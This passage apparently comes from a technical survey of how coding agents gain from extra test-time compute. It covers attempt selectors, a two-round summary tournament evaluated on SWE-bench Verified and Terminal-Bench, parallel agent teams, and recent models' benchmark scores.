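*SWE-World* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026) both choose among eight attempts. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a reward model to guide the agent, so its gain does not come only from drawing more samples.

The gain from eight attempts depends mostly on the selector. *SWE-World* trained a model to act as a virtual test runner, which reads a patch and predicts which tests would pass. With this model as the selector, the pass rate rose by 13.2 points and was still climbing at eight attempts. Two older selectors, choosing from the same attempts, added only 4.4 and 4.6 points.

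Other selectors improve little or not at all after four attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports results for a reward model and for a method that grades patches against a checklist the model writes itself. With the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, going from four attempts to eight lowered the pass rate from 62.2% to 61.6% under the reward model and from 63.0% to 62.8% under the checklist. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the pass rate rose by 1.4 points under the reward model and did not change under the checklist.

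### A second round of attempts

An agent's attempt can be useful even when it fails, because it may have found the right file or ruled out a wrong explanation. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, built a method that reuses such information:

1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts at a task.
2. The model condenses each attempt into a short summary of its hypotheses, progress and failures.
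3. Summaries compete in pairs. The model judges each pair eight times, and the majority decides which one advances, until four remain.
4. The agent makes 16 new attempts in fresh environments, with the four summaries in its prompt.
5. A second tournament picks one of the new attempts as the final answer.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified and on 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The method never used the benchmarks' hidden tests to choose an attempt.

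| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Full method | Gain in log-odds | Terminal-Bench, one attempt | Full method | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 0.35 | 47.0% | 59.1% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 0.23 | 52.5% | 64.8% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 0.40 | 40.6% | 56.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 0.27 | 37.9% | 48.9% | 0.45 |
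| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 0.37 | 31.3% | 38.6% | 0.32 |

Every model improved, by 4 to 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7 to 16 on Terminal-Bench. Stronger models did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. The method narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 11 points to 8 on SWE-bench Verified, but widened it from 21 to 26 on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench has 88 tasks, so each task is worth more than a point and small differences between the gains there mean little.

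Most of the improvement comes from the first 16 attempts and choosing well among them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tournament on the first round alone raised the score to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. The second round added about two points to each score.

Kim and colleagues found that, for both models they tried, selection was more accurate using summaries of the attempts than using the full records, which contain long stretches of terminal output. Comparing two summaries at a time also worked better than comparing all 16 at once.

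In a test on 100 SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet's average pass rate rose only from 69.9% to 70.9% in a second round where each new attempt saw the summary of one earlier attempt. The rate reached 75.1% with four random summaries and 78.1% with summaries of the four tournament winners. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern. An agent may therefore gain little from revising its own failed work, as in the revision experiments on short functions, and more from comparing several attempts.

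Kim and colleagues also report that 99.2% of Opus's new attempts on SWE-bench Verified succeeded when all four summaries described successful attempts, compared with 0.1% when none did. Task difficulty probably explains much of this difference, because an easy task produces summaries of successful attempts and would be easy the second time even without them. The experiment that varied the summaries on the same 100 tasks is better evidence that the summaries help.

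After the second round, more tasks had 16 successes out of 16, but more also had none. If only one or two of the first attempts succeed, the tournament may eliminate them, and the new attempts then start from four failures. The agent did solve a few tasks on which all 16 first attempts had failed. On most tasks, however, the second round made the agent more reliable at solving what it had already solved at least once. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect when it raises pass@1 but lowers pass rates at large k.

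Second-round attempts also took fewer steps, with Opus averaging 41 per attempt in the first round of SWE-bench Verified and 14 in the second. Each task still took 32 attempts and over 200 judgments in total. Sonnet with the full method scored higher than Opus with one attempt (75.6% against 70.9%), but it would not save money.

### Larger budgets for agents

An agent can also use more compute within one run, by working longer or calling on other agents. *SWE-Master* raised the limit on an agent's turns from 25 to 150, which gave the agent time to explore the project and write more tests of its own. The number of attempts is then a poor measure of compute, because one long run may use more tokens than several short ones.

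*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) puts both uses of compute on a common scale. Its tasks come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, which scores programs on the quality of their solutions instead of passing or failing them. The paper proves that if an agent makes independent attempts and keeps the best one, its Elo rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of Elo points.

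The coding agents improved no faster than this logarithmic rate as their budgets grew, even though they could revise their work and learn from feedback. Expert human contestants did improve faster. A long run by a current agent therefore seems to be equivalent to a series of fresh attempts, and the paper finds that larger token budgets are best split among more parallel sessions.

Agents that share information can do better than independent ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including GPU programs, formal proofs and software exploits. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. Members of a team can build on one another's work, and separate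 teams keep the variety that makes repeated sampling useful.

At equal dollar cost, the small model's teams beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. This result extends the equal-cost comparisons from short functions to tasks that take an agent many steps. It depends on having a verifier, such as a proof checker or a speed test, that can score every attempt, and a bug report does not provide one.

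### Parallel attempts in the strongest models

Developers' published coding scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are little help in estimating how much parallel attempts would add. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports one score per model on each coding benchmark. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 62.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On FrontierCode 2.0, the scores range from 41.1% to 49.1%. Most scores come from each model's highest effort setting, so they include long reasoning, but the document reports no separate scores for several attempts with selection.

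A table that R&D World (2026) published in June separates single-agent from multi-agent results only for BrowseComp, a test of web research. Using several agents raised Claude Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.3% to 88.5%. For coding, the table again has one score per model.

The best estimate for coding is therefore still the gain of 4 to 8 points that Kim and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, using models that have since been overtaken. That gain may not carry over in full to newer models, because Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on the same benchmark, which leaves at most 4.5 points to add. The benchmark also has known flaws. Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, although some of the remaining failures there also come from broken tasks.

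A single attempt is also becoming harder to define. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, on one engineering task. If it does so in a benchmark run, a pass@1 score may already reflect a lot of parallel sampling and selection.
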